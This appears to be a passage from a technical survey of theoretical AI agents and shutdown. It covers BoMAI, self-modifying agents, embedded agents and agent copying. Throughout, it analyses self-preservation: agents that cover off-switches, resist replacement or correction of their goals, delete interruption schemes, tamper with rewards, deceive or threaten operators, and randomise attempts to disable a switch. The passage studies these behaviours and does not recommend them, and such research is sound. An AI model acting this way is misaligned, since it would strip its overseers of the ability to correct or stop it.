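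Suppose an episode has 50 steps and BoMAI expects a reward of 0.6 per step for doing what the operator asks, for a total of 30. It also has a plan for taking over the world, which requires the operator to leave the room after step 10 and run a program. By then BoMAI has collected at most 10, and it will get 0 for the other 40 steps. Nothing the program achieves outside can make up the difference, because BoMAI values only the current episode's rewards. A clever enough agent could infer that there is a world outside the room, but even an omniscient one couldn't use that world to increase its reward for the episode.

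BoMAI has to learn all this, though, and it could learn the wrong thing. The operator's reward ends up in a memory cell on the computer. BoMAI might form the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the cell contains, even after the episode is over. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later sets the cell to the maximum reward. As with the display and the camera, if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis predicts BoMAI's experience just as well as the intended one.

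### Making the outside world expensive to think about

Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior. In their design, each hypothesis about the world is a program that can use only $\ell$ cells of memory during an episode, when it must turn actions into percepts and rewards, but any amount between episodes. The hypothesis's prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.

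During an episode, an accurate hypothesis only has to simulate the room. Once the episode ends, it can compute what happened outside in the meantime. A hypothesis in which the current episode's rewards depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions has to simulate those events during the episode too, which should take more memory. If it needs 20 extra cells, a $\beta$ of one half reduces its weight by a factor of about a million, and a $\beta$ of one tenth reduces it by a factor of $10^{20}$.

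Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if its rewards correspond to some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. BoMAI plans with its most probable hypothesis, and they prove that from some point on, this hypothesis is always benign, with a probability that approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. An agent that plans with a benign hypothesis expects no extra reward from affecting the outside world.

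The proof compares the true hypothesis with all those that use more memory than it does. If the true one starts with more than $c$ times their combined weight, the chance that they outweigh it infinitely often is less than $1/c$. Making $\beta$ smaller makes $c$ larger. When $c = 1{,}000$, there is a chance of more than 99.9 per cent that BoMAI eventually stops using these hypotheses for good. Its chosen hypothesis also becomes accurate for the actions it takes. By assumption, any hypothesis that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory than the true one, so once BoMAI has stopped using such hypotheses and its chosen one is accurate enough, the chosen one must be benign.

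This argument depends on three assumptions. BoMAI must give some prior weight to the true environment, which makes the design require far too much computation to run in practice. The room must keep information in for as long as the door is closed. And modelling the outside world during an episode must take more memory. Cohen and colleagues call this last one the Space Requirements Assumption, and they don't prove it. As preliminary evidence, they looked at agents that had scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, and found that those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the idea that bigger systems generally take more memory to model, but it has little bearing on a hypothesis that needs only one shortcut from an outside event to a memory cell.

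The result also holds only in the limit, and it doesn't give a time by which BoMAI will be safe. Cohen and colleagues give only informal reasons for expecting BoMAI to be safe earlier. They expect it to learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it. A human mentor, separate from the operator, could teach it this during the episodes in which BoMAI hands over control in order to learn. As with Mentee, these episodes become rarer, and BoMAI eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

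### The operator inside the room

The sealed room protects the outside world, but the operator is inside it with an agent that maximises the reward they give. BoMAI therefore has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise mistakes. Cohen and colleagues accept this because such mistakes don't threaten anyone's survival and people can learn from them. If a proposed solution proves wrong, a team can enter the room with a new proposal and ask BoMAI for the best argument against it.

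BoMAI might also threaten the operator with some disaster outside unless they give it a reward of 1. It would have no reason to call the disaster off afterwards, since it doesn't care what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues think the operator could safely ignore such a threat, because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. This seems right for an open threat, since the operator can leave and do nothing, but an operator whom BoMAI has deceived wouldn't know what to avoid doing. The protection against deception is that BoMAI has no reason to aim for outside effects, because it gains nothing from them.

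In his later essay, Cohen thought a room like this could probably be built, with tight restrictions on the operator's movements and many tripwires that end the episode if the seal is in danger. He didn't expect many developers to go to the trouble unless the law required it, and many of them will want agents that plan over the long term. The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues mention this in passing, as an assumption behind all results in computer science, but it means that nothing in the room, including the operator, can alter BoMAI's own program.

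## Agents whose code the environment can rewrite

BoMAI's guarantee lasts only as long as nobody alters the program that runs it. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that designers can use Cartesian models quite safely as long as nothing can break the agent's brain, age it, or affect it through drugs, heat or magnetic fields. He expected future systems to face a huge number of attempts to alter them. He and Ring had moved parts of the agent into the environment one at a time, starting with its program. In their 2011 papers, the program's text is part of the environment, but a device outside the environment still executes it, infinitely fast.

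### An offer to become a simpleton

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) considers an agent modelled on AIXI that can rewrite its own program. The environment can read the program but not change it. Rewards can therefore depend on which program the agent runs, whereas in AIXI's hypotheses they can depend only on its actions.

Orseau and Ring used this set-up for a thought experiment they called the "Simpleton Gambit". The agent is offered a very high reward, more than it could get any other way, for turning itself into a program that takes one default action forever. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that an agent that maximises utility accepts, because nothing else would give it as much. The agent loses its intelligence, but intelligence was useful to it only for getting utility.

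Orseau and Ring compared agents that seek reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge. By the same reasoning, each should accept an offer that raises its own utility. The goal-seeker would accept if the change brought about its goal sooner, and the prediction-seeker if its percepts became perfectly predictable. The knowledge-seeker is harder to tempt, because the observations it received as a simpleton would have to keep ruling out more hypotheses than its own experiments could.

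Accepting the offer is risky because it may be false. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and earns 0.5 per step by working. It assigns probability $p$ to an offer of 1 per step being genuine, and if the offer is false, a simpleton earns nothing. Accepting is worth $100p$ and refusing is worth 50, so the agent accepts only if $p$ is above one half. An agent with the same prospects needed a probability of just 1 per cent to try a delusion box, because it could go back to work if the box failed, which a simpleton can't do.

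Orseau and Ring call such agents mortal in the sense that they can lose the program that pursues their utility, even if percepts keep arriving and something keeps acting on them. Martin and colleagues instead used "death" to mean that the percepts stop.

### The equation once the code can change

In the second half of *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment both read and write the agent's program. At each step, the agent now outputs a setting for its delusion box, an action in the inner environment, and proposed code for its next program. It then receives a percept $e = (x, c)$, where $c$ is the program that will choose the next action and $x$ is the rest of the percept. The program $c$ may differ from the one the agent proposed.

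The agent's first program, $c_0$, chooses the action $a$ with the highest value $v_t(h,a)$ after the history $h$, where

$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{e=(x,c)} \rho(e \mid ha)\,\Big[\,w_{t,|h'|}\,u(h') + v_t\big(h', c(h')\big)\Big], \qquad h' = hae.$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's prediction (for AIXI, the universal mixture), $u$ is its utility function, and $w$ is the weight given to a future step. AIXI would have $\max_{a'} v_t(h',a')$ in place of the last term, because it assumes that it will pick the best action at every later step. The modifiable agent instead takes the program $c$ that it would have by then, computes that program's action $c(h')$, and evaluates that action. It uses its present beliefs and utility function throughout, however different the later program may be.

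### A switch that replaces the program

With this change to the formula, the result is the opposite for Armstrong's second button, which reverses the agent's program. Suppose again that the agent makes one object per step for ten steps, and that a press after five steps installs a program that destroys objects. Armstrong's agent expected ten objects with or without the press. The modifiable agent predicts what the new program would do, so it expects to end with none after a press. If it gives a press a probability $p$, it expects $10(1-p)$ objects with the button uncovered and 9 with a cover, so it fits the cover whenever $p$ is above 0.1.

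The agent still needs a reason to believe that the button replaces its program. Each percept shows the current program, so the percepts record any past replacement, but only a running program can read that record. If the press removes $c_0$ permanently, $c_0$ can never use that evidence. It can learn what the button does from a replacement that the operators later undo, or infer it from what it knows about computers.

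Undoing a press may also be difficult. Suppose the new program uses the same equation but counts each object as a loss. A second press would bring back a program that makes objects, which is a very bad outcome by the new program's utility function, so the new program guards the button too. Armstrong's agent, by contrast, would have let the operators change it back once it had been reversed.

The agent doesn't oppose changes as such. If a new program would make two objects per step, the agent would give up some objects to have it installed. An agent that seeks reward may even consent to a program that does worse work, if its reward doesn't depend on the work. Suppose it earns 0.8 per step, and the operators promise 0.9 per step to whatever program comes next. If it expects no reward when they break the promise, it accepts once it thinks the probability that they will keep it is more than about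 0.89. The operators would in effect be using the simpleton's offer to get their switch pressed.

### When a reward-seeker becomes a survival agent

A delusion box removes this option, because an agent that already receives the maximum reward can't be offered more. Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent behaves as though it cared only about keeping its code. To make the comparison exact, they define a survival agent whose utility at step $t$ is

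$$u_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t = c_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It looks $m$ steps ahead, like the reward-seeker, and tries to have its original program for as many of those steps as possible.

Their argument for the equivalence has two special conditions:

- The agent's program can only be its original program or a simpleton, which always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0.
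- The box can change the reward the agent receives without hiding any information from the inner environment, so the agent can still see what its true reward would have been.

Suppose the agent knows the true environment and acts optimally. While it has its original program, it sets the box to give a reward of 1. Conversely, if the reward is 1, the program must be the original, because the only alternative is the simpleton, whose box outputs 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two agents have the same utility at each step. Since they also look equally far ahead, they have the same optimal behaviour.

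The agent therefore resists even harmless replacements of its program. Suppose its operators want to install a program that leaves the box alone and earns 0.9 per step by honest work. With 100 steps left, the agent would lose 10 in reward by allowing this, so it would give up almost 10 to prevent it. It would resist the simpleton too, and the only difference is how much reward it would give up to do so.

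### How far the equivalence reaches

Ring and Orseau say that their special case applies more generally, and that optimal reward-seekers in the real world could behave precisely like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. But the match is precise only if there are just two possible programs. Suppose a third program differs slightly from the original but also sets the box to 1. The reward-seeker could become this program without losing any reward, whereas the survival agent would lose everything. With many possible programs, a reward-seeker should guard whatever keeps its box at 1, and its code only to the extent that the code does so. This conclusion is weaker but hardly more comforting, since any program that the operators would want to install is likely to stop using the box.

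The second condition ensures that using the box doesn't make it harder for the agent to notice threats to its code. Agents with other goals don't have this advantage. The goal-seeker generally has to replace its percepts to satisfy its goal in the box, and then it can't see who is approaching its computer. Ring and Orseau expect it to look for a safe state first, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then to use the box for long enough. It might instead pursue its goal without the box, unless that put its code at greater risk.

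For the prediction-seeker, Ring and Orseau consider a simpleton that lets every percept through the box unchanged. In a complex world, this would cause many wrong predictions, so the prediction-seeker also tries to keep its code. But to find out what threatens its code, it has to watch the world, which causes wrong predictions too. They think it may find the box appealing anyway. An operator might find it easier to approach than the reward-seeker, which can keep watching the world while using its box.

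The argument also concerns an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau find it reasonable to assume that a learning agent will come to behave the same way, but they don't prove it, and their own result about the survival agent gives some reason to doubt it.

That result means that the survival agent stops exploring in some environments. In the paper's example, action 1 leaves the agent's program alone, while action 0 deletes it for one step and restores it at the next. Each time the agent tries action 0, it loses one step's utility and becomes more confident that the action does nothing else. If the agent looks 100 steps ahead, no discovery can be worth more than 100 steps' utility. Once it puts the probability that action 0 is useful below about 1 per cent, the expected gain from another try is less than the utility it would lose, so it never tries action 0 again. If the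 environment then changes so that action 0 would protect its program from some later danger, the agent will not find out.

So a learning survival agent may fail to protect itself because it was too cautious earlier. An operator shouldn't count on this, because the agent gives up only those actions that have seemed harmful, and it may already know an effective way to cover the button.

### The knowledge-seeker takes risks

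A knowledge-seeking agent also needs its program, because a simpleton can't plan experiments. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of losing its program makes the agent more timid. They show that it still can't be reduced to a survival agent by considering a related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever a percept differs from its prediction. If a modified agent receives only predictable zeros, as they assume, every surprise implies that the code is intact. But intact code doesn't imply a surprise, because an intelligent agent can sit in an empty room where nothing unexpected happens.

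Suppose the agent can spend 100 steps in a sealed vault, where its code is safe, or in an open laboratory, where each step carries a 1 per cent chance that someone permanently replaces its program. In the laboratory, it would keep its program for an average of about 63 steps. A survival agent chooses the vault, and so does a reward-seeker that can take its delusion box along. The surprise-seeker chooses the laboratory, because it would find no surprises in the vault and can expect about 31 in the laboratory if half of its percepts there surprise it. It would still benefit from making the laboratory safer, so an operator who wanted to replace its program could expect it to resist too.

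Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 version of the knowledge-seeker works only in deterministic environments and may mistake noise for information, so it could watch a detuned television forever. The 2011 agent might therefore choose a vault after all, if the vault contained a source of noise. Orseau expected a new version, which he was working on with Lattimore and Hutter, to avoid this flaw.

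### Three ways to value a future self

Ring and Orseau's equation predicts the future using the program the agent would have by then, but evaluates it using the agent's current utility function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues examined what happens if designers change either of these choices. In their model, each action includes a choice of the agent's next policy or next utility function. The agent knows what each choice would do and can make any change at any time.

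Let $u_t$ be the utility function before the action and $u_{t+1}$ the one after it, and let $\pi$ be the policy the agent is evaluating and $\pi_{t+1}$ the policy that the action installs. The value of an action is then one of the following, where $h'$ is the history after the next percept:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi}(h')\big]\\
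\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The subscript on $V_t$ means that $V_t$ scores every later step with $u_t$. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9. It earns 0.6 per step if it plays well and would earn 0.1 per step if it no longer cared which move it made. The change takes effect after the current move.

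| Value function | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of replacing it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | keeps it |

The hedonistic agent judges its future by the new function, which gives 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The ignorant agent judges by the old function and assumes it will keep playing well, so it sees no difference. The realistic agent also uses the old function but predicts that its later moves will be careless, so it expects $0.6 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.5$.

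Everitt and colleagues say that agents built on a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense. One example is Armstrong's agent, which wouldn't give up one object to stop a reversal of its program. Such an agent may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. An agent could model self-modification accurately and still use the ignorant value function, so giving it this knowledge doesn't necessarily make it protect anything.

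After its utility function changes, the hedonistic agent may care only about surviving with the new one. Everitt and colleagues compare such an agent to a computer virus, which is very simple but can still be hard to stop. They also allow for a milder outcome, in which the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open when each outcome occurs.

### What the realistic agent preserves

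Only the realistic agent reliably preserves its original goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every later policy will also act optimally by the original utility function, along the history that actually occurs. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally up to now and considers a new policy that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so the new policy has a lower expected value than the first one, and an agent that acts optimally won't choose it. The agent may still adopt harmless changes, such as a faster program that makes the same decisions.

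Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that his result also holds for ignorant agents, since changing nothing is one of the options they are indifferent between. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, so it rules out harmful changes that Hibbard's result allowed.

Everitt and colleagues assume in their theorem that percepts don't depend on the agent's self-modifications, so nothing in the environment can reward the agent for changing its code. Without this assumption, a realistic agent changes its program whenever the change serves its current utility function. This is why the modifiable agent in Ring and Orseau's equation, which is realistic, would still accept the simpleton's offer and sell its program for enough reward. The theorem also doesn't prevent the chess agent from altering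 the chessboard program to report a win, because the agent would keep its goal of receiving reward and pursue it by tampering.

Their model leaves out changes made by anyone but the agent, but they conclude that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function. Suppose the designers of the chess agent decide that it should let beginners win, which would earn it only 0.2 per step by its old utility function. Letting the designers make the change is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.4$ to the agent and preventing it is worth 6, so the agent would sacrifice up to 3.6 to prevent it.

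Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may also remove parts of its program that its designers included for good reasons. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it may turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. If its designers made it explore at random, it may stop, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme is also part of the agent, so it would be at risk too. A realistic agent that could edit its program would predict the actions the scheme forces on it, find them worse than its own, and delete the scheme.

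### Memory that the environment can edit

An agent with a secure program can still act badly if someone edits its memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring isolate this problem by keeping the program fixed. In an environment that resets the agent's memory after each failure, every deterministic agent fails at every step, but an agent that chooses actions at random sometimes succeeds. The paper gives the random agent's average reward as $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. By its definition of the environment, the average should be $1 - 1/|\mathcal{A}|$, since only one action fails. The two formulas agree when there are two actions, but with ten the random agent averages 0.9 per step and the deterministic agent still gets 0.

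Whether an agent acts randomly matters to operators who restore it from a saved copy each time it tries to disable its switch. If the situation is the same each time, a deterministic agent keeps repeating the same failed attempt. An agent that varies its attempts at random, with a 1 per cent chance of success each time, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Orseau and Ring compare the need for randomness to mixed strategies in game theory, where a player has to be unpredictable to an opponent.

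They also sketch an agent that takes into account that its memory may be false. Its policy depends only on its current memory $m$, and its designers choose the policy by how well it does over the whole future, including steps at which $m$ is wrong. Unlike AIXI, this agent can have a reason to prevent its memory from being erased. If the agent would lose two objects by relearning its task after an erasure, but only one by covering the button, the best policy covers the button when an erasure is likely enough.

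To act well, such an agent has to estimate which environment would have given it the memory it finds, without knowing how many steps have passed. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose the probability

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m}\gamma_t,$$

where $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $q_t$ is the memory that $q$ produces at step $t$, and the discounts $\gamma_t$ add up to $\Gamma$. An environment that always produces $m$ contributes its full weight. One that runs through all possible memories and reaches $m$ only at step 20 contributes about 1.2 per cent of its weight, if $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$ and the count starts at zero.

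Actions make this much harder. To choose an action, the agent has to predict what it will do with its next memory. At that point it won't know which memory came before, so it has to consider what it would have done with every possible earlier memory, and so on without end. Orseau and Ring stop the regress by averaging over all possible sequences of actions, regardless of what the agent would actually have done. This gives odd results if, for example, the environment writes the agent's actions into its memory and the agent finds 100 ones there. An agent that always outputs a one would produce this memory with certainty, but the average multiplies the memory's probability by $2^{-100}$. Orseau and Ring concede that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

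The case where the environment can edit both the agent's program and its memory is left open. The agent could then no longer detect a false record by checking whether its current program would have taken the recorded actions, because a different program may have taken them. An agent that acts at random has a similar problem even if the environment cannot edit its program, because it might have produced almost any record.

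## Agents computed by their environment

An environment that can edit both the agent's program and its memory can edit the whole agent. Orseau and Ring considered this case in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, and then had the environment run the program as well. They started from an agent with a limited computer, a kind of agent that AIXI's definition does not cover.

### A program with limited time and memory

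AIXI as defined would compute forever and never act. In 1995 Stuart Russell proposed a more practical standard, bounded optimality, which is met by the best program that a given computer can run. At each step, the computer runs the program for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't produced an action by then, the computer sends a default action and the program continues calculating at the next step.

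Orseau and Ring combined this standard with an average over environments like AIXI's. They consider programs that use at most $\tilde t$ computing steps per interaction and $\tilde l$ bits of space, which has to hold both the code and everything the agent remembers. At step $t$, the program $\pi_t$ reads only the latest percept. It outputs an action $a_t$ and the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that will run next, which might be a copy of $\pi_t$ with the percept written into it. The value of a program is

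$$V(\pi_t, h_{<t}) = \sum_{\langle a_t, \pi_{t+1}\rangle} \pi_t(\langle a_t, \pi_{t+1}\rangle \mid e_{t-1}) \sum_{e_t} \rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\Big[\gamma_t\, u(h_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h_{1:t})\Big],$$

where $h_{1:t}$ is the history including step $t$, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the discount. The prediction $\rho$ is best understood as a universal mixture that the designers have biased with everything they know about the world.

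The equation contains no $\max$ because the maximising happens only once, when the designers choose the initial program $\pi_1$ that has the highest value. After that the program just runs. AIXI, by contrast, picks the best action at every step. No computer can carry out the designers' search exactly, but a real machine could run the resulting program.

### The environment returns the next program

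So far only the agent can change its program. In the next version, which Orseau and Ring call space embedding, the program outputs a candidate $\pi'_{t+1}$ and the environment returns the actual next program $\pi_{t+1}$, as in their 2011 equation. The program now also contains the agent's memory, so the environment can edit that too. An ideal computer outside the environment still runs the program.

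Orseau and Ring then drop separate actions and percepts from the equation, because the exchange of programs carries the same information. For example, a robot's program can move an arm by writing the command into part of its candidate program. The environment reads that part, moves the arm, and writes the new camera image into another part before returning the program.

### The environment does the computing

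Space-time embedding removes the outside computer. The agent gets only as much computation as its surroundings provide, so it computes less per step on an overheated processor and more on a better one. The designers no longer need the time limit $\tilde t$. The agent can also act to improve the physical device it runs on, an effect AIXI can neither predict nor control.

Both the agent's candidate and the environment's response are now results of the environment's own computation. Orseau and Ring merge them into a single step, which leaves only a sequence of agent states $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ and the final definition:

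$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\Big].$$

- $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of the agent's states before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ also includes the state at step $t$. Each state consists of code and memory together.
- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into $\pi_t$ next. It covers the running of the program and anything that interferes with it.
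- $\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the discounted utility at this step, and $V(\pi_{1:t})$ is the value of everything afterwards.
- $\Pi$ is the set of all possible states, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains only those of at most $\tilde l$ bits.

Without the length limit $\tilde l$, the best first program might be infinitely long, because its environment is not yet known and extra bits could prepare it for more possible environments. Orseau and Ring interpret $\tilde l$ as the number of bits that programmers are ready to write. The limit applies only to the first program, $\pi_1$, and the agent can grow afterwards if the environment makes that possible.

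Orseau and Ring warn that the agent's boundary may blur or disappear soon after the start, although the symbol $\pi_t$ suggests that the agent remains a distinct object. From then on, $\pi_t$ is just the part of the world that the utility function takes as input, and the designers can define $\pi_t$ to cover the entire environment.

### The off switch as an ordinary event

Orseau and Ring call their agents mortal but don't discuss off switches. They say that an embedded agent can in principle predict changes to its own code and memory, such as humans updating it with new sensors or more efficient code. According to them, AIXI and AIXItl can't do this even in principle, because their hypotheses have no variable for the program. Neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. It reasons about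 its own code, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that its model leaves out the vulnerability of its computer and program to the environment. Outsiders could submit new code to a Gödel machine along with a proof that it is better, but Orseau and Ring consider this only a restricted form of external modification.

If a program can predict an update, it can predict a shutdown in the same way. When an operator cuts the power, the next state is a program that has stopped running, and $\rho$ assigns that state a probability like any other. A pause is a series of states in which the program doesn't advance. A changed memory and a reversed program are other possible next states. For AIXI, it mattered a great deal whether an intervention fell on the agent's or the environment's side of the boundary, but here there is no boundary between them.

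Shutdown is also no longer automatically worth 0. In the theory of Martin and colleagues, death ends the percepts and therefore the rewards. In the final equation, the world continues after the agent is switched off, and being off is worth whatever the utility function $u$ assigns to what follows. Subtracting a constant from every reward could make AIXI switch itself off. Subtracting a constant from $u$ would lower the value of every program equally and leave their ranking unchanged, provided that the probabilities in $\rho$ add up to one.

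Whether the agent resists being switched off depends on which program the designers select. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define $\pi_1$, such as programmers, have genuine choice, and that the winning program need not represent the utility function anywhere inside it. A program could therefore win and guard its switch without having a goal of staying on, as long as it scored higher than the programs that don't guard theirs.

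A program that does try to predict its own future must also account for the effects of its own calculations, because computing anything changes its environment. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by scoring each program from outside, so the best program handles self-reference to whatever extent is useful in its environment. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) examined agents that have to do such reasoning themselves. In one model based on formal logic, simple approaches either let the agent put off an important task forever or prevent it from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself. If a program with the second fault accepted its operators' updates only after proving that the updated version would still serve its goal, it might block a harmless update just because it couldn't complete the proof.

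### A heart and a count of live cells

To illustrate the framework, Orseau and Ring use a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. The first program sets the cells in a small square, and the cells around it may be in any state. Part of the square contains a pattern called the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 at every step while this pattern survives and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best program keeps its heart intact for the most steps on average, and it may need sophisticated ways to learn about gliders and avoid them. Unlike the survival agent, it doesn't have to preserve the rest of its code.

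Orseau and Ring also mention a utility function that counts the live cells in the whole grid. They don't compare how the two utility functions would affect a switch, so here is a small example. Suppose an operator outside the square can stop the agent by firing a glider that destroys its heart, and has a 1 per cent chance of doing so at each of 1,000 steps. A program that works adds ten live cells per step, and these remain after it stops. A shield blocks every glider. The designers can choose among four programs, and for simplicity they count the live cells only at the end.

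| Program | Steps with the heart intact | Live cells at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Works from the start without a shield | 99 | 990 |
| Builds a shield in 20 steps, then works | 820 | 8,000 |
| Builds, in 5 steps, a pattern that adds ten cells per step by itself | 99 | 9,500 |
| Builds the same pattern in 50 steps | 99 | 5,700 |

If utility depends on the heart, the designers select the program with the shield. This program doesn't need a model of operators, because the shield could be a fixed arrangement of cells that absorbs whatever hits it. Operators could still rewrite everything except the heart and the shield without lowering utility.

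If utility counts live cells, the agent's survival matters only if it helps produce them. The designers select the program that quickly builds a self-sustaining pattern, and this program does not interfere with its switch. However, firing the glider stops the agent but not the pattern. If the pattern takes 50 steps to build, the shield is again the best choice. If destroying the agent scattered enough live cells across the grid, the best program would provoke the operator into firing.

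### An environment that punishes one program

If the environment can read an agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment. Orseau and Ring prove this by observing that, for any agent $\pi$, there is an environment that gives $\pi$ a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1.

The environment has to keep a record of the agent's original program. If it checked only the current program, the agent might escape by changing one irrelevant bit.

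AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal even when it is outside its environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that this is because acting on a universal prior doesn't lead to enough exploration. But in an environment that punishes a particular program, no amount of exploration helps, because nothing the agent does affects its reward.

The optimal program $\pi^*$ still exists, because it needs only the highest average over the environments in $\rho$.

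The construction is artificial, but operators can do something similar by reading a program before they run it and scrapping it if it contains code for a shield. Suppose the designers in the example count live cells and can choose only between the first two programs. The program with the shield is worth 8,000 if it passes inspection and nothing if it doesn't. The designers would prefer the unshielded program, which is worth 990, only if the inspection caught the shield at least 88 per cent of the time.

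### Does the framework assume too little?

Wyeth and Hutter, whose own joint AIXI departs much less from the original, grant that space-time embedding seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness. But they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. Hibbard's book describes this lack of assumptions as both a strength and a weakness, since the equation can express any way of embedding an agent but provides no method for calculating $\rho$. Orseau and Ring concede that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$, which represents the universe we live in. They also admit that for narrow AI their framework might be a step backward from Russell's, because it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

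The criticism seems right about off switches. The results in the table depend on an invented $\rho$, and a slower pattern changed which program won. The utility function is just as unconstrained. If $u$ is 1 whenever the agent started as a certain program, that program is optimal regardless of how it treats its switch. So the equation alone doesn't determine whether the agent will resist being switched off.

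The best reply is that designers can add the missing assumptions. A reader's comment under *Save the princess*, a LessWrong post about AIXI and utility functions, proposes a special case of the framework. The designers specify a computer architecture, including the changes of state that its rules allow. They then predict the computer's behaviour with a prior like Solomonoff's, but multiply the weight of a history by a factor $p$ between 0 and 1 each time the computer breaks those rules. With $p = 0$, the rules always hold, and the result is a version of AIXI that has limited computing resources but is still separate from its environment. With a larger $p$, the agent can rely on its computer to some extent, but it can also discover that the world can reprogram it, and may use this to reprogram itself in ways the architecture doesn't allow.

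Whether this proposal selects a program that guards its switch depends on what the designers count as a rule. Suppose a program receives a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps, so that it would lose 500 if its power were cut halfway. If a power cut breaks the rules and $p = 0.001$, the expected loss is about 0.5, which is less than the reward of 1 the program would give up by spending a step building a guard. If the designers instead include the switch in the architecture and give it a 10 per cent chance of being used, the expected loss is 50, and they select a program that builds a guard. Describing the switch accurately therefore makes resistance more likely. Leaving it out gives only temporary protection if operators pause the agent rather than shut it down for good, because the selected program may learn from the first pause and then build a guard.

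### Copying, moving and deleting an agent

Space-time embedding also does not settle which part of the environment's computation is the agent, and therefore what it means for the agent to die. Orseau later examined these questions in a simpler setting, in two papers about agents that the environment can copy, move and delete. Both papers are in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014).

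Each agent occupies a slot, which we can picture as a robot body or a computer. At every step the agents act, the environment copies the contents of some slots into others, and each remaining agent receives an observation. An agent that stays where it is counts as copied into its own slot. If the environment doesn't copy an agent into any slot, the agent is gone. The agents don't know which slots they are in, and Orseau assumes that they don't interact.

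An agent that maximises its future reward needs a rule for whose reward counts. A copy-centred agent counts the rewards of all its copies and divides the weight equally among them. Without this division the total could be infinite. For example, if the number of copies doubled at every step, it would grow faster than a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the weight of each reward. A slot-centred agent counts only the rewards that arrive in a particular slot, like someone who cares only about the balance of one bank account.

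In the first experiment of *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014), an agent that knows its environment can stay where it is for a reward of $R'$ or have the environment move it to another slot for a reward of $R$. The copy-centred agent moves whenever $R$ is larger than $R'$. The slot-centred agent never moves if $R'$ is positive, because rewards in another slot are worth nothing to it.

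In the second experiment, the original isn't deleted until one step after the copying. During that step the original receives 0 and the copy receives $R$. The copy-centred agent gives each of them half the weight, so with a discount factor $\gamma$ the value of always moving satisfies

$$V = \tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12\,(R + \gamma V), \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{R}{2-\gamma}.$$

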